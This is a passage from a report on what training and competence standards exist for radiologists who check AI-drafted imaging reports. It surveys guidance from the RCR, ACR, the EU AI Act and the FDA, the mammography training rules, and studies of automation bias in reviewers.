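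Users should also know that a tool's performance can drop suddenly, and they should have someone to contact when it does. A department can quickly check whether they have a contact by asking a night-shift radiologist whom she would call.

The third point concerns explanations. Many models can't show why they reached a result, so software may add what Kitamura and colleagues call a pseudo-explanation. One common type is the saliency map, a coloured overlay that highlights the parts of the image that seem to have influenced the output most. Users should understand that such maps may be less reliable than the explanations of a model designed to be explainable. A bright patch over the top of the right lung gives a reviewer a reason to look there, but it doesn't confirm a pneumothorax, and areas that are dark on the map may still be abnormal.

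Kitamura and colleagues call their work a syllabus, not a curriculum. It lists what people should learn without prescribing or supplying a way to teach it, because, they reason, different people may benefit from different presentations of the same material. In the societies' joint press release, RSNA (2025) adds that this lets institutions adapt the content, and expects residency programmes, continuing education and hospitals deploying AI to build on it. Nearly 30 experts from the four societies took part, and they must have found it easier to agree on a list of topics than on a course.

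The syllabus is not a course, so a hospital can't send staff on it. If a vendor advertises a course that follows the syllabus, the hospital knows which topics it covers but still has to ask how long it lasts, what participants do, and whether anyone checks what they have learned. The word "competencies" may mislead, since most of what the article describes for users is knowledge and awareness.

### The Royal College of Radiologists

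In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) deals with AI partly through its general rules for reports. Its *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (third edition, 2025) apply to everyone who interprets and reports imaging, whatever their profession. A report's author should be registered with the relevant regulator, have training that meets their professional body's standards, and work within a defined scope of practice. They should also keep up with professional development, audit and, where it applies, revalidation, the periodic check through which British doctors keep their licence to practise. Radiographers and sonographers who report should do so in teams led by consultant radiologists.

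The guidance covers AI-assisted reporting in three bullet points. Departments should integrate validated tools in ways that make reporting safer and more efficient. Reports should clearly identify AI-generated content, and a named human author, who is responsible for the final report, should review, verify and approve all of that content. Employers have to provide "adequate training" on any AI they deploy locally.

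When a radiologist rewrites one sentence of a draft, corrects a measurement in the next and leaves the third alone, the RCR's wording doesn't make clear whether the label belongs on each sentence, on a section or on the whole report. Each department will have to choose and train its reviewers accordingly.

The RCR also says, in a passage on templates, that AI-generated report formats should not imply a degree of scrutiny that hasn't taken place. This may matter more to reviewers than the three bullet points do. If a draft reports a normal heart size and no pleural effusion, a radiologist who signs it without looking at the heart or the pleura is claiming to have made checks that she didn't make. Under this rule, a department can treat that as a fault even when every sentence in the report is true.

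The training duty falls on employers, and the RCR says they should not permit or require anyone to work beyond their level of knowledge and competence. A radiologist with no training in a drafting tool could arguably cite this when declining to review its drafts. When work is outsourced, the company that employs the radiologist may not be the organisation that deployed the AI, and the standards don't specify which of them must provide the training.

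The word "adequate" has no definition in the reporting standards, but the RCR's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), published in March, gives some idea of what it might mean. All staff should have appropriate training before a tool goes into clinical use, and the training should begin early, while the hospital is still planning and acquiring the tool. The RCR expects the vendor to supply:

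- teaching materials, including example cases;
- the patient groups and types of scan for which the tool has validation and approval;
- the abnormalities it should detect, and its known limitations;
- the places where it tends to go wrong.

The RCR's example for the last item is a tool that can't detect lung nodules next to the mediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart and the great vessels. A radiologist who knows this can search that area most carefully on every scan the tool has cleared. She wouldn't know where to look from a general warning that the tool "may miss nodules".

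The RCR also says staff should learn to interpret the output in its clinical context and to recognise when to question or override it. Ideally, they would practise overriding incorrect results in a simulation or offline system. This is the closest the American and British documents come to recommending training in the review task itself. A department that has built a set of practice cases with wrong AI output could also use them as a test, by recording who overrides the errors and who accepts them, but the RCR doesn't suggest this.

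The monitoring guidance also contains the nearest thing to a renewal rule. New staff should receive training at induction, and existing staff an update when a tool changes significantly. This is arguably better than a fixed date, because an annual refresher could fall eleven months after a new version has changed the tool's behaviour. But this relies on somebody noticing the change and deciding that it is significant, and the RCR doesn't give a threshold.

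Departments should use their monitoring results in staff training. If an audit shows that the tool keeps missing one type of abnormality, the training should highlight it. The RCR prefers that departments audit the tool against pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as alternatives. Pathology and outcomes take longer to collect than signed reports, but they can reveal an error that both the software and the reviewer made.

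The guidance doesn't apply to most of the software that writes reports. The RCR excludes large language models, which generate text, and multimodal models, which can also take in images. It says only that training programmes should cover these technologies so that staff stay informed about them. The best British description of reviewer training therefore covers tools that mark images, and a department with a drafting tool has to adapt it. Most of it should carry over, but the department would need to add invented comparisons and findings on the wrong side to the vendor's list of known errors, and drafts with omissions to the practice cases.

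The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft on reporting workflows requires radiologists to verify reports written by large language models "for accuracy and context". It also requires vendors to declare the limitations of their algorithms and provide simple guidance on accuracy, with clinical examples. Under the draft, doctors should never assume that an algorithm's report is 100% accurate, and training before deployment should include attention to these risks. The draft doesn't describe how radiologists would verify the reports.

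The draft describes reporting before the AI analysis as a "rare event". When it happens, the radiologist may want to look at the images again once the AI result arrives and amend the report if necessary, keeping anchoring bias in mind. The RCR advises only trainees to read first without the AI, so a department that wants an independent first read from its consultants would go further than the draft.

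The draft's status is uncertain. The RCR did not list it among its open consultations in mid-November 2026 and does not seem to have published a final second edition. The first edition, *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021), was due for review in 2025. A hospital can borrow the draft's wording, but should describe it as a draft and check for a final version before citing it as College policy.

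### Radiographers and the rest of Europe

American and British guidance both cover radiographers, but in different roles. Under the American parameter, technologists who are part of an AI workflow should be trained in the tool's purpose, the images it needs, and how to recognise and correct poor image quality. This protects the reviewer, since a badly positioned film can produce a bad draft, but it isn't training in reviewing. British radiographers who report are full reviewers, and the RCR's reporting standards apply to them. Their professional body, the Society of Radiographers, joined the RCR and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine in calling for a properly trained and funded workforce in response to a regulator's consultation on AI in healthcare, according to the RCR's *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*.

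According to Li and colleagues, the European Society of Radiology recommends AI training at every stage of a career, from medical school through residency to continuing professional development. This would suit general AI literacy, which takes time to build, but would do less for a consultant whose department installs a drafting tool next month. European practice was some way from career-long training in 2023, when *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*, a review covering all medical imaging professionals, found that most of the available teaching was sporadic and took place outside formal academic education. New courses were expected within the year, according to the review, so provision has probably improved.

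*Radiology AI training and assessment* (2025) argues that the RCR should take the lead in setting standards for AI education, and that trainees need access to enough teaching before anyone assesses them. It notes that few radiologists have experience with AI and that access to the tools varies between British training regions. A national examination held now would partly measure where a trainee worked. Unequal access matters less when a hospital tests its own reviewers, because they all use the same tool.

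There is a good argument for not specifying a number of training hours. A radiologist might need only twenty minutes to learn a tool that just moves suspected bleeds up the worklist, while learning to review full CT drafts could take days, so no single figure would suit both. The ACR's advice to match training to the complexity of the use therefore makes sense. But this doesn't explain why the societies set no test, since a test can use cases from whichever tool the reviewer will be working with. A more likely reason is that they had little evidence to base one on. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a 2026 review, found that radiology's AI training programmes seldom assessed competence objectively and that few studies followed learners over time. Without results from objective assessments, a professional body would have had to guess at a pass mark.

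## What law, accreditation and certification require

The professional bodies did not specify how long reviewers should train or what they should be able to do afterward. Legislatures, accreditors and certifying boards could specify both, since each can set conditions for running a hospital or working in one. Several now require or recommend training in AI, but almost always in general terms. The closest thing to a precise, binding standard is an American mammography rule from the 1990s that isn't about AI.

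### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts training into law. It regulates providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A hospital that runs a drafting tool is therefore a deployer, as is a radiologist who buys one for her own practice.

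It is less clear whether an employed radiologist is also a deployer. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Global approaches to AI in radiology* (2025), which reports on an international roundtable, applies the term to both healthcare organisations and the professionals they employ. But the wording of the definition seems to fit an employee better as a member of the deployer's staff. The difference matters because a deployer has to arrange the training, while staff only have to receive it.

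Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI literacy. *AI literacy*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, defines the term in the Act's words as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The article originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

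That duty is now weaker. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, requires only that they "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The change was partly due to the burden on smaller businesses. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

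A hospital still has to consider what its staff already know, where they will use the AI and on whom. Giving billing staff and radiologists the same slide deck would do this poorly. The duty also covers others who use AI on the hospital's behalf, which should include radiologists at an outside reporting company. But a hospital that arranges suitable teaching has probably met Article 4 even if a radiologist learns nothing from it.

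Two other articles are more relevant to the reviewer's job, though both apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to supply it in a way that lets them understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A provider might satisfy much of this with a clear manual and a switch that hides the draft.

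Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. For a drafting tool, those people presumably include whoever signs the reports. The article lists competence and training separately, so a certificate of attendance seems weak evidence of both. Authority and support could matter as well, because a radiologist may have the authority to correct a draft but a reporting target that leaves her no time to do it.

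The amendments delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Both will apply to AI covered by the EU's product legislation, including its medical device rules, from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Hospitals already have a literacy duty, but their competence duty won't start for about two years.

Most diagnostic imaging AI should count as high-risk, because EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs a diagnosis. The amendments exclude software used solely for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a "safety component". That exclusion wouldn't help a vendor whose report-drafting software is itself a medical device that needs outside assessment. A tool that only tidies the grammar of a dictated report may fall outside device law.

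Older products are a larger gap. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A private clinic could therefore keep using a drafting tool from 2027 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign trained reviewers, as long as the vendor didn't significantly change the tool's design. Few vendors are likely to leave a drafting tool unchanged for long.

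The European Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. It can do this for Article 14 but not for Article 26, so hospitals would still have a duty to assign trained people. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would go further, and neither article would then apply directly to medical devices. A hospital writing its standard should check the status of that proposal before citing Article 26 as a future obligation.

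The Act could affect outsourcing because it applies to deployers outside the EU if people use the AI system's output inside the EU. A company in London or Sydney that uses a high-risk drafting tool to read scans for a hospital in Dublin would probably have to assign trained reviewers, just as the hospital would.

The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26. The Commission could use them to explain what "necessary competence" means for someone checking a diagnosis. Until it does, a hospital has to decide for itself, and it seems sensible to record why it chose its standard.

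### The United States

American law on imaging AI applies mainly to manufacturers. For several types of software, FDA regulations set "special controls", which are conditions a manufacturer must meet to sell the device. The controls for triage software (21 CFR 892.2080) require the labelling to describe the intended user, the training that user needs to use the device appropriately, and situations in which the device may fail. The controls for software that marks suspected lesions are similar.

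A hospital buying one of these tools can therefore ask the vendor for its description of user training. The regulation doesn't require the hospital to provide that training or the radiologist to complete it. Congress has limited the FDA's power to interfere with how doctors use legally marketed devices, and the states license doctors. Investigational drafting tools, such as those in use at Radiology Partners, have no authorised labelling yet, so clinicians have the least official material for reviewing these drafts, which is the hardest kind of review.

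Accreditors could require hospitals to train staff in AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance's education and training element, one of seven, hospitals should train staff in the AI tools they use, in a way that suits each role, and tell them where to find the relevant policies. The guidance is voluntary and is not an accreditation standard.

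The two organisations announced that playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. These cover AI governance across a whole organisation, including the pharmacy and the appointments desk as well as radiology, so a department using a playbook will need to look for the part about individual reviewers. If the playbook recommends "role-specific training" without specifying which errors a radiologist must be able to find in a draft, the department will still have to work out most of the training standard itself.

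The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American residency programmes, requires radiology residents to spend at least 12 weeks on breast imaging. It sets no comparable minimum for AI and doesn't specify how many AI drafts a resident should correct under supervision, so each programme decides both.

The American Board of Radiology certifies individual radiologists and, unlike the societies, already has questions, examiners and a pass mark. Its examinations cover imaging informatics as well as image interpretation, so a candidate may well have to answer a question about AI. The examinations test whether candidates can read images and know the subject, but they don't measure how often candidates correct a wrong draft or introduce an error into a correct one.

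Doctors don't legally need board certification to practise medicine, although many hospitals require it. Radiologists maintain it partly by answering short online questions throughout the year. The board could fairly easily add cases with AI output to those questions, which would reach practising radiologists much sooner than a change to residency.

### Eight hours for a new kind of mammogram

The United States has a national training standard with numerical requirements for one part of radiology, mammography. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, the FDA regulates the people who read mammograms as well as the machines. The requirements are in title 21, section 900.12 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

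To read mammograms independently, a doctor needs a licence, 60 hours of education in mammography, and either board certification or at least three months of formal training. The doctor must also normally have read 240 examinations under supervision within six months. After that, the doctor must read at least 960 examinations every two years and complete 15 hours of continuing education every three years.

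Another clause requires a doctor to have at least eight hours of training in a "new mammographic modality", meaning one in which she has no previous training, before she reads mammograms from it independently. Radiologists who had learned on film needed eight hours before they read digital mammograms, and another eight before they read tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes a series of low-dose X-rays and a computer assembles them into thin slices.

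This rule is a useful precedent because it applies to fully qualified doctors, depends on what each of them has already learned, and must be met before their first independent reading. It also gives hospitals a reason to keep records, since inspectors check readers' qualifications at mammography facilities every year.

Doctors meet the eight-hour training requirement by attending, without having to pass a test. Facilities must compare positive mammograms with biopsy results and review each doctor's outcomes at least once a year, which should eventually reveal poor performance. But the regulation sets no minimum detection rate, either before a doctor starts or later.

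Results vary widely among doctors working under these rules. GE HealthCare's *Treat AI like a resident*, an article from a company that sells imaging equipment and software, cites American data on 2.3 million screening mammograms from 2011 to 2018. The share of patients whom radiologists called back for more tests ranged from 6.7% to 16.7%, and the cancers they found ranged from 2.2 to 9.4 per 1,000 examinations. Some of this variation must come from differences between patients, and some from chance. The figures can't show how much wider the range would be without the rules, but they make it hard to treat the required hours as proof that two doctors read equally well.

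The rule doesn't cover AI review either. A mammographic modality is a technology for taking X-rays of the breast, and software that marks the resulting image isn't one. A radiologist who moves from film to digital mammograms needs eight hours of training. If she then starts checking marks made by software, this clause requires no further training, though that change may alter her work at least as much.

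Copying the eight hours into a standard for AI would take 160 hours for 20 radiologists, or about 20 working days. X-ray technology changes every decade or so, but an AI vendor might release three significant updates in a year, and eight hours for each would take three days of every reviewer's time that year. It would be better to borrow the trigger, so that reviewers could not sign independently until they had trained on the kind of output they review.

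### Japan and the United Kingdom

When Japan revised its public insurance fees in 2022, it made safe management of diagnostic AI software a requirement for the highest supplement that hospitals could claim for image reading. To meet it, a hospital must follow the relevant professional society's guidelines and put an experienced full-time radiologist in charge of managing the software.

This gives a finance director a reason to care and gives staff somebody to call when a tool goes wrong. It doesn't require each radiologist who uses the software to pass a test or train for a set number of hours. Japan revises its fees every two years, so the conditions may have changed.

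In Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 already require employers to make sure that staff who carry out X-ray and CT examinations, or evaluate the results, are adequately trained, and to keep records of that training. The regulations don't cover MRI or ultrasound and set no requirements for AI, but a hospital could include AI training in the same records.

New rules may come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in September 2025. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence received 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is enough to ensure safety and performance.

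The Commission published its blueprint on 10 September 2026. It is an advisory body without statutory powers, so the blueprint does not yet bind hospitals, and the government has yet to respond formally. The main recommendations in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) are about products. New AI models would start with a restricted authorisation and receive a fuller one if they performed safely under close supervision. None of the main recommendations sets a training standard for the clinicians who would supervise the models.

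HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a proposed "AI readiness toolbox", which the health departments would develop for specific products and hospitals could use to assess themselves. Hospitals that share their methods could see a collection of other hospitals' practices. Contracts would set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital have each promised. The Commission hopes this will stop frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility once a tool is in use.

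The L-plate scheme could in time lead to a reviewer standard. Under the blueprint, early versions of a model could go to hospitals that can demonstrate "sufficient AI readiness". To count as ready to supervise an unproven drafting tool, a hospital should arguably have to show that its radiologists catch the tool's mistakes. If the government accepts the recommendation, the toolbox would be a natural place for that requirement.

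*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from HSSIB, England's health safety investigations body, welcomes the recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Design affects training because a screen that shows the draft before the image creates a problem for reviewers that a better design would avoid.

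In its January position on regulation, the Royal College of Radiologists made five recommendations on evidence, monitoring and liability, but none was a training standard for users. It does want vendors to supply "model cards", short summaries of a model's training data and limitations, and to tell clinicians about every update. Both would help whoever teaches reviewers. If a department isn't told about updates, it can't know when its training is out of date.

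In February, the College, the Society of Radiographers and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine went further on training, calling for funded training pathways and protected time to be an integral part of regulation, according to Digital Health's *Clinicians must lead on AI in healthcare, say medical bodies* (2026). Such a rule would address the usual reason training doesn't happen, which is lack of time. The three bodies didn't specify a number of hours or a test.

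The Royal College of Radiologists responded to the blueprint in September. In *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), its president, Stephen Harden, promises that the College will support doctors' training in AI. In the MHRA release, he mentions a national lecture series for all doctors, but he does not mention a test in either statement.

### The instruments compared

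The table puts these instruments beside the society guidance. "None" means that the instrument sets no such requirement for reviewing AI output.

| Instrument | Binding? | Hours | Content | Performance test | Pass mark | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Yes, now | None | AI literacy suited to the person and setting | None | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, for high-risk medical devices from August 2028 | None | "Necessary" competence and training | None | None | None |
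| FDA special controls | Yes, on manufacturers | None | Labelling describes user training | None | None | None |
| US mammography rule (not about AI) | Yes | 8 for each new modality | The new modality | None; yearly review of outcomes | None | 15 hours of general mammography education every 3 years |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No | None | Training suited to the role | None | None | No fixed interval |
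| US board certification | Not by law; many hospitals require it | None | Radiology, including informatics | Of reading and knowledge, not of correcting drafts | For the board's own examinations | Online questions each year |
| Japanese fee conditions | For hospitals claiming the supplement | None | Safe management of the software | None | None | None for individual readers |
| UK Commission blueprint | No | None | Workforce capability and hospital readiness | None | None | None |
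| ACR-SIIM parameter | No | None | The model's inputs, limits and output | None | None | Further training encouraged |
| ARCH-AI | Only for centres seeking recognition | None | Documented training, instructions for use | None | None | Further training recommended |
| Four-society syllabus | No | None | Properties, use, limits, safety, feedback | None | None | None |
| RCR guidance | Professional guidance | None | The tool's weak points, when to override it | Practice on wrong output recommended, no test | None | When a tool changes significantly |

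The table offers little to a hospital looking for an established standard for training reviewers. None of the rows on AI lists required hours, and the only pass mark is for an examination in another subject. The legally binding instruments also tend to give the least detail about training content, while the detailed ones are voluntary.

The most direct possible counterexample is in Sweden. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' report on its roundtable, the Swedish Society of Radiology has produced two-page learning materials on using AI tools in clinical practice, and it certifies radiologists who complete them successfully as able to use such tools. Two pages could explain automation bias and warn of common errors, but they can hardly contain enough cases to measure how often someone misses a wrong draft. The report doesn't mention a pass mark or an expiry date for the certification.

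The Radiological Society of North America offers an online certificate course in imaging AI. It teaches radiologists about AI in general, which should help them question vendors, but it can't use cases from the specific version of a drafting tool that their hospital recently installed.

The mammography rule shows that a national standard can set fixed hours, and the RCR recommends the right kind of exercise, which is practice in overriding wrong output. A department could build a respectable programme from these, but no ready-made standard combines training, a test on AI-drafted reports and a date for repeating it.

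### Whether reviewers need a separate standard

Perhaps nobody has written such a standard because nobody needs one. Radiologists already have a licence and years of specialist training, and they are legally responsible for what they sign. On this view, anyone who can read a chest X-ray can tell when a description of it is wrong, so an extra qualification would take time from patients to certify a skill radiologists already have.

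This is partly right. A course on AI won't help a reviewer who can't recognise the edge of a collapsed lung, and the ACR includes unaided reading in its definition of a qualified end-user. But a licence shows that a doctor could read images unaided, and the mammography study described earlier, in which radiologists looked less closely after the AI had missed a cancer, suggests that the same doctor may read differently after seeing an AI's opinion. American regulators have also asked for more than a licence before, when they required the eight hours of training from doctors who were already qualified to read mammograms.

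Another objection is that radiologists have been correcting other people's drafts for generations. In a teaching hospital, the resident writes the report and a senior radiologist, called the attending, checks and signs it. GE HealthCare cites a radiologist who said she needs to be able to trust AI the way she trusts a resident. Attendings check a new resident's work more closely than a good senior resident's, and difficult cases more closely than easy ones, but they are always responsible for the report. Participants in the Royal College of Radiologists' roundtable similarly suggested that an AI tool may be more like an "additional clinician" who needs supervision than like a drug.

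The comparison with supervising a resident is a good guide to responsibility but a weaker reason to skip training, because much of what makes that supervision work is missing with software. An attending knows who wrote the draft and what that resident tends to get wrong. She can ask whether he looked at the top of the lung, and he remembers the correction. His weaknesses also don't change overnight, as software's can after an update. Software also fails in ways that people don't, as the four-society syllabus warns.

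An attending learns how far to trust a resident from how often the resident's reports need correcting. Hospitals often have no similar record for their AI software, so a reviewer may be unable to adjust her scrutiny to the tool's past performance. GE HealthCare cites interviews with 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe, in which the most common way of monitoring AI was to compare its output with the final reports afterward, by hand.

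GE HealthCare also recommends starting with work that a radiologist can check quickly, and gives report drafting as an example. That's reasonable when the AI drafts an impression from findings the radiologist has just dictated, but not when it drafts the full report, because checking a full draft for omissions takes about as long as reading the image.

In an experiment described in the article, twenty radiologists from seven Dutch centres assessed lung nodules and then saw an AI's recommendations. Afterwards they changed their nodule count in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of malignancy in 32 and their advice on follow-up in 12. The radiologists clearly took the software into account, but the article doesn't report how many of the changes were improvements, so we can't tell from these figures whether they were supervising the software or following it.

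The analogy is also weak because being an attending shows that a radiologist has corrected residents' drafts, but not how many errors she missed. Some attendings are surely excellent at catching errors. If experience with residents' drafts carries over to AI drafts, an attending should easily pass a test on AI drafts, and the hospital will have lost very little by asking her to take it. Radiologists who don't work in teaching hospitals may have no recent experience correcting residents' drafts.

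The strongest practical objection to a training standard is that the products differ too much. A standard written for a tool that flags bleeding on head CT would be useless for a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, and would be out of date by the next version. This is a good argument against a national syllabus with a fixed list of facts. The roundtable answered that doctors need both general principles and skills specific to each use of AI, and that specialist training should cover those skills. The mammography rule takes a similar approach by requiring training in any modality new to the doctor, without listing what the course must contain.

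A standard for AI could be written in the same way. It could require each reviewer to correct a set of a tool's drafts, some of them wrong, before signing drafts from that tool, and again after any significant change to it. The national text would be short and last through many versions of the tool, while the hospital would supply the cases. This would also avoid making every small clinic follow the same course, which was the worry about the original Article 4.

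The objections count more against a compulsory national course than against a requirement to show competence. The burden of a competence requirement depends on how many cases the test needs, which is a real concern for a small department. The test's usefulness also depends on choosing the right errors. A set of drafts full of misspelt drug names would be easy to make and easy to pass, but it would not show whether reviewers can find a pneumothorax that the draft omits.

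## Which errors reviewers miss, and the skills this calls for

To choose the right errors for a test, a department needs to know which ones reviewers miss. There is little direct evidence on this. Most studies of AI drafts measure how quickly radiologists finish and the average quality of the signed reports. Setting a training standard requires the detection rate (the share of erroneous drafts whose error the reviewer corrects), which is much harder to find.

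### What the Northwestern study measured

The Northwestern Medicine study of AI drafts is one of the few to study radiologists during ordinary hospital work. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported from a draft between November 2023 and April 2024 with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they began using drafts. Twelve radiologists read the chest films and 15 read films of other body parts. Reporting from a draft was 29 seconds faster on average, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no clear change in speed, which makes it less likely that something else in the hospital explains the saving.

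The colleagues rated 400 reports from before the AI drafts were introduced and 400 from after on a four-point scale, and found no difference in accuracy. They noticed omissions and extraneous content about as often in both groups. Radiologists issued addenda to correct signed reports 16 times before the drafts and 17 times with them.

These results are reassuring about the average report, but they are weak evidence about rare, serious errors. Suppose reviewers let a serious error through in 1% of reports without drafts and 2% with them. Two samples of 400 reports would then contain about four and eight such errors, a difference that chance could easily produce. The raters also didn't always agree on what counted as an error, and they gave the same accuracy score in only 61% of cases.

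Addenda are an even weaker measure, because someone has to notice an error before anyone can correct it. Radiologists at Northwestern issued them for about 0.14% of reports. In Lim and colleagues' emergency department sample, raters found an unacceptable miss in 13.9% of their ratings of radiologists' own reports, about a hundred times as often. The patients and methods differed, but a gap that large suggests that addenda record only a small part of the errors.

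Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 11,980 drafts were wrong, or how many of those the radiologists corrected, which is the study's main gap. These numbers can't be inferred from the amount of editing, since the word error rate counts a changed adjective the same as an added pneumothorax. Radiologists could also choose whether to load a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for easy films. The study also did not compare readings of the same film with and without a draft. Huang and colleagues suggest double reading to address this.

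### Drafts with known errors

The simplest way to know which drafts contain errors is to add them deliberately. Acosta and colleagues did this on a small scale in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. They had GPT-4, a large language model, write drafts from the original reports of chest CT scans and add one to three errors to half of the drafts. One board-certified radiologist and two residents edited the drafts, and an experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors. The 30 reports that began as drafts contained about eight such errors, compared with about 11 in the 29 that began as normal templates.

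That difference could be due to chance, and only about 15 of the 30 drafts contained inserted errors. The paper doesn't report how many of those errors the readers removed, or which kinds, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. Several of its authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI.

The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong. An invented nodule was therefore highlighted, but an omitted one couldn't be, because the draft didn't mention it. This matters to anyone copying the set-up, since highlighting may help reviewers catch invented findings but not omitted ones.

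*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study with a better comparison. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray separately, one from an AI draft and the other without one. Reports that began as AI drafts scored slightly higher for quality, 4.36 against 4.12. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. The drafts seem to have helped the juniors on average, but the average doesn't show what they did when a draft was wrong.

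Reporting times can't show whether a fast reviewer has excellent judgement or is just accepting whatever the AI suggests. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists each reported 50 chest X-rays with and without AI suggestions, which they could accept, change or reject. Writing time fell by 7.8% on average, which could be chance, but by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted many suggestions. Report quality stayed about the same.

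Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, writes that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% on CT and 31% on chest X-rays when clinicians used Aidoc's First Read, in an evaluation of over 20,000 images. He doesn't name the researchers or a journal, or describe the comparison group, and a search did not find the original report. A hospital considering First Read should ask the company for the full study before relying on either figure. Aidoc (2026) lists automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting.

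Even a large, real fall in errors can hide poor review. Suppose 1,000 scans each show one important finding, and a radiologist working alone misses 100 of them. Software then drafts reports for the same scans and omits the finding in 100. Using the drafts, the radiologist confirms the 900 findings that the software included and adds 40 of the 100 that it omitted. Her misses have fallen by 40%, from 100 to 60, yet she signed 60 of the 100 incomplete drafts without correcting them. Working alone, she might have missed only 10 of those 100 findings, or more if the software tends to fail on difficult scans.

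A trial in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue samples, had a similar result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI assistance. In 477 (9.1%), they reached the right diagnosis after getting it wrong unaided. But the AI's suggestion was wrong in 120 of the 5,264, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 93 of those 120 (77.5%) and was right in only 26. Pathologists would probably have gotten some of these cases wrong without the AI, so we can't attribute all 93 errors to it. Still, a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have considered the AI assistance a success.

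### Wrong advice and experienced readers

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in radiology dates from 2023. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

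| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages probably don't carry over to everyday work. Few departments would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, and choosing a category is a different task from editing a report. But even the very experienced readers, who did much better than the others, miscategorized more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

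Experience may help least with the most important errors in AI-drafted reports. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, readers at every level of experience were equally susceptible when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding. A downgrade resembles an omission in a draft because both make the patient's condition look less serious than it is. A department that exempts consultants from training because of their experience could therefore be relying on that experience to catch the errors it helps with least.

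Warnings don't seem to stop clinicians from following incorrect AI advice. Elnaeem cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed such advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians the AI's explanations did not eliminate the harm.

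In another experiment that the review describes, 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays with AI help. A more accurate model improved their performance but also made them more likely to accept its suggestions. Accepting more suggestions from a good tool is sensible, but it may also let the tool's occasional errors through more easily.

Most of this research used AI output in the form of marks, scores or categories. Drafted text could be more persuasive because it reads as though someone has already thought the case through, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly. Elnaeem adds that no comparable experiment has given sonographers wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, so a department writing a standard for ultrasound has to extrapolate further.

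### Six kinds of draft error

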